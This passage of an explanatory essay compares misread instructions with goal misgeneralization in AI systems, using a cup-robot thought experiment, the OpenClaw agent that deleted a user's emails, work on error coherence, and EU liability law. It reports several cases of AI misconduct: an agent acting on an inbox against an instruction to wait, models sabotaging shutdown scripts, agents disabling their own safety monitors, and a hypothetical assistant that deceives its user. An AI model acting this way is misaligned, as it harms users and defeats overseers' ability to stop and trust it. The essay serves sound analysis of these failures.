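A misread instruction can make some of these claims true but not others. For example, the cup robot could do harm by skilfully fetching the wrong thing, but it nearly always fetches the right one if the user repeats the request in the canonical wording.

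### When skill makes a mistake worse

Suppose the four cups hold different medicines. A wrong medicine does 10 units of harm, and a missing one does 1. On the 40 misread requests, the robot delivers 38 wrong medicines and twice delivers nothing, for a total of 382 units. A robot that fumbled all 40 and delivered nothing would do 40 units of harm. These totals depend on what reaches the user and how harmful it is, so they are the same wherever we draw the agent boundary.

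Competence doesn't always make things worse. If the cups hold acid, a spill might do 10 units of harm and a wrong delivery only 1. If every failed delivery is a spill, the skilful robot does 58 units of harm and the fumbling one 400. Langosco and colleagues write that the only risks from capability failures are accidents, but accidents can be serious. Their better point is that a competent agent can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", because a fumbling agent is unlikely to complete a long series of steps that all have to go right.

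Shah and colleagues give an example of skill causing harm. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees in a simulated forest, which regrew more slowly when fewer trees were left. At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the forest usually had 10 trees. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared the forest in most copies of the simulation, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, it still cut down every tree. Similarly, the agent that followed a misleading partner scored far worse than it would have by doing nothing.

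### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The software then compressed the earlier material (a step called compaction), and Yue says the instruction to wait was lost. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, though AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

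Compaction works a bit like a goal encoder, because it turns a user's words into a shorter representation that the agent acts on. In this case it seems to have dropped part of the instruction rather than confused it with another. The agent then worked efficiently towards something Yue had not asked for, and a less capable agent would probably have left more of her inbox intact.

The explanation comes from Yue, who was not sure it was complete. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

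### Would a more capable system misread less?

The effect of greater capability depends on which part of the system improves. If only the policy improves, Ngo and colleagues' warning applies, and the robot delivers slightly more blue cups. Although Shah and colleagues worry about goal misgeneralization, they write that larger models and more training data can often make systems more robust. For example, if a larger language model in the encoder learns that crimson is a shade of red, the misreading disappears.

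The agent boundary affects this claim mainly by changing what "more capable" means. If only the policy counts as the agent, capability means skill with cups, which can't correct a misreading. If the encoder is also part of the agent, capability includes skill with language, which can correct one. Two people who draw the boundary differently could therefore agree about what every possible upgrade would do and still disagree about whether greater capability fixes misreadings.

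Yue's agent shows how specific the improvement may have to be. The agent had apparently understood the instruction to wait, since it waited in the test inbox. A larger context window or better compaction might have preserved the instruction, whereas faster email handling alone would have led the agent to delete more.

Fewer misreadings don't guarantee less harm, either. Suppose a new version of the cup robot halves both the encoder's misreadings and the policy's failures, so that it delivers about 20 blue cups instead of 38. If its owners then trust it with jobs where each mistake does ten times as much harm, the total harm rises about fivefold. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) observes that people give AI more consequential tasks as it becomes more capable.

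### Asking again

A user can test whether a clearer instruction helps by repeating the request, first in the same words and then in the canonical wording.

| What went wrong | Same words again | Canonical wording |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder sometimes misreads "crimson" | Often the red cup | Red cup |
| The encoder always misreads "crimson" | Blue cup | Red cup |
| The policy ignores its encoding and always goes to the blue cup | Blue cup | Blue cup |
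| The robot understands the request but pursues blue cups anyway | Blue cup | Blue cup |

If the canonical wording works, the claim that a clearer instruction won't help is false for that failure. If it doesn't, the user still can't tell whether the robot ignores its instructions or understands them and pursues something else. Soares's worry about systems that understand us without sharing our goals applies only in the second case.

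Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant of this kind that has learned to book restaurants for a woman named Alice and keeps doing so after a pandemic begins. When Alice asks for a video call instead, the assistant correctly identifies what she wants, so rephrasing the request would not help. It still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant, then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

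Yue's agent is a harder case because it kept going after she clearly told it to stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling it afterwards that she "couldn't get you to stop until I killed all the processes". The reports don't establish whether her stop messages reached the model before it took its next actions, or how it interpreted them if they did. After she stopped it, the agent acknowledged her rule, apologized and promised not to do it again. This response is weak evidence about what went wrong, since a language model can produce a fitting apology whatever the cause.

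### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a request many times also shows whether the errors are random or systematic. Hägele and colleagues measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

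The cup robot scores 1 on a run if it brings the right cup and 0 if it brings the wrong one, and we assume it never drops a cup. If it brings the wrong cup in a fraction q of the runs with a given wording, its average score for that wording is 1 − q. The squared bias is then q² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q.

Suppose there are ten ways of asking for the red cup, and users try each one ten times. Two very different encoders could each produce 40 wrong cups:

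| Encoder | Wrong cups | Average bias² | Average variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads four of the wordings every time | 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreads every wording 40% of the time | 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Hägele and colleagues applied the split to language models from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They found that the random share of a model's errors grew as it reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

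This is not very reassuring about misread instructions, because an encoder with fixed weights will usually encode the same words the same way in the same scene. Its misreadings will therefore tend to be systematic.

An error can be systematic without any goal behind it, although Hägele and colleagues link systematic error to "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". For example, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested predicted scientific advances too late, with median errors from four months to over two years. This gives little reason to think the models wanted science to slow down. Conversely, a robot that always tried to pick up the blue cup but often grabbed the red one next to it would show high variance even though its goal stayed constant.

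In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one member of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another conceded that parts of the paper's accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the main result.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that a perfectly coherent model may give varying answers because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had another AI model group the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, so their answers almost always agreed.

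Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did much worse. A model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was. Graham and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge such models by how often they give bad answers, which doesn't show whether a model has one bad goal or switches between several. A count of blue cups doesn't show this either.

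### A reason to resist

A system has a reason to resist correction only if its wrong goal lasts long enough for a correction to interfere with it and the system in some way takes that interference into account. The cup robot meets neither condition, because each new request replaces the encoding and its policy has no information about being corrected. A robot with a lasting goal of fetching blue cups would also have delivered about 95 of them in the 100 runs, but this one delivered 38.

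If the encoder always reads "crimson" as blue, the fault may last for years. But it has no effect until somebody uses the word, and the robot still brings a green cup when asked for one. The evidence for a lasting goal would be stronger if the robot brought blue cups without being asked, hid them so nobody could take them away, or interfered with attempts to retrain it.

The strongest reply is that a single request can keep a software agent working for days, and being shut down during that time would prevent it from finishing. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. So a system may resist correction without having any goal beyond its current task.

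However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The apparent self-preservation seems to have come largely from how the models interpreted an ambiguous request. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company could not tell whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight.

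A system can also be hard to correct without having any reason to resist. If an encoder drops the word "don't", the robot will ignore "don't move" as well as "don't pour that", because the correction goes through the same faulty encoder as the original request. This could easily look like defiance. A useful test is to stop the robot by a route that doesn't involve language, such as a power switch. Yue's agent stopped when she killed its processes, and none of the reports suggest that it tried to prevent this.

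These tests are less informative for very capable systems. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical deceptive model that knows its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well while they are watching. Good behaviour in a test would not rule out this kind of deception. There is no reason to suspect it in a robot that confuses two colour words, but the same confidence would be a mistake with a system that could plan it.

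### What the labels suggest

Calling a dangerous outcome a "perception failure" can make it sound minor. If a radar operator mistakes an airliner for a bomber and shoots it down, the cause is an error of perception, but nobody would describe the event mainly that way. The label may also make it easier to avoid blame, since a company could say "the encoder misheard" instead of accepting responsibility. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports a talk by the researcher Kate Crawford, who discussed Yue's inbox and criticized companies that respond to harm by saying "the algorithm did it".

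The case against the term "goal misgeneralization" is that it raises fears the evidence may not support. Under the published definitions, applying the term to the cup robot doesn't imply that the robot will resist correction. But people who know the term often know it from stories like the one in Shah and colleagues' paper, in which an AI hacks into banks and bribes programmers to approve its code. Shah and colleagues call that story speculative and "quite implausible" as written, although they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. A company that took the term too seriously might spend months checking the robot for deception when teaching it more synonyms would have fixed the problem.

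Both objections are about what people infer from a name, and both seem right. An incident report can avoid the problem by stating what the system did, whether a clearer request corrected it, whether the error recurred, and what happened when someone tried to stop the system.

### Who answers for the harm?

European law will soon let people injured by a misread instruction claim compensation without working out which module was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous directive.

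Suppose a company builds a medicine-fetching robot with an encoder from another supplier, and a misread request leads to an injury. If the encoder is defective, the robot company is liable because it built the encoder into its product. The supplier is also liable if its encoder made the robot defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever one pays can try to recover money from the other under national law. The injured person therefore only needs to attribute the failure to the robot as a whole, though which module failed still matters to the two companies.

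The injured person must prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they can reasonably be expected to use it. Asking for medicine in one's own words would presumably count as such a use. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the injured person shows that it is likely, a court must presume it. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption.

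The supplier can escape liability by proving that the robot's design or the robot company's instructions caused the defect. For instance, the robot company might have ordered an encoder that only had to handle canonical instructions, then sold the robot to people who would phrase requests in their own words. A written contract for the encoding would be valuable evidence. If the supplier is a small software firm, the robot company may have agreed in advance not to recover money from it.

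Many misread instructions would not cause harm that qualifies for compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Getting a blue cup instead of a red one involves none of these. Deleted personal emails could qualify, but deleted work emails would not. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is not liable under these rules for money the agent loses.

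The EU had planned separate liability rules for AI but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In October 2026 the European Parliament was split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).
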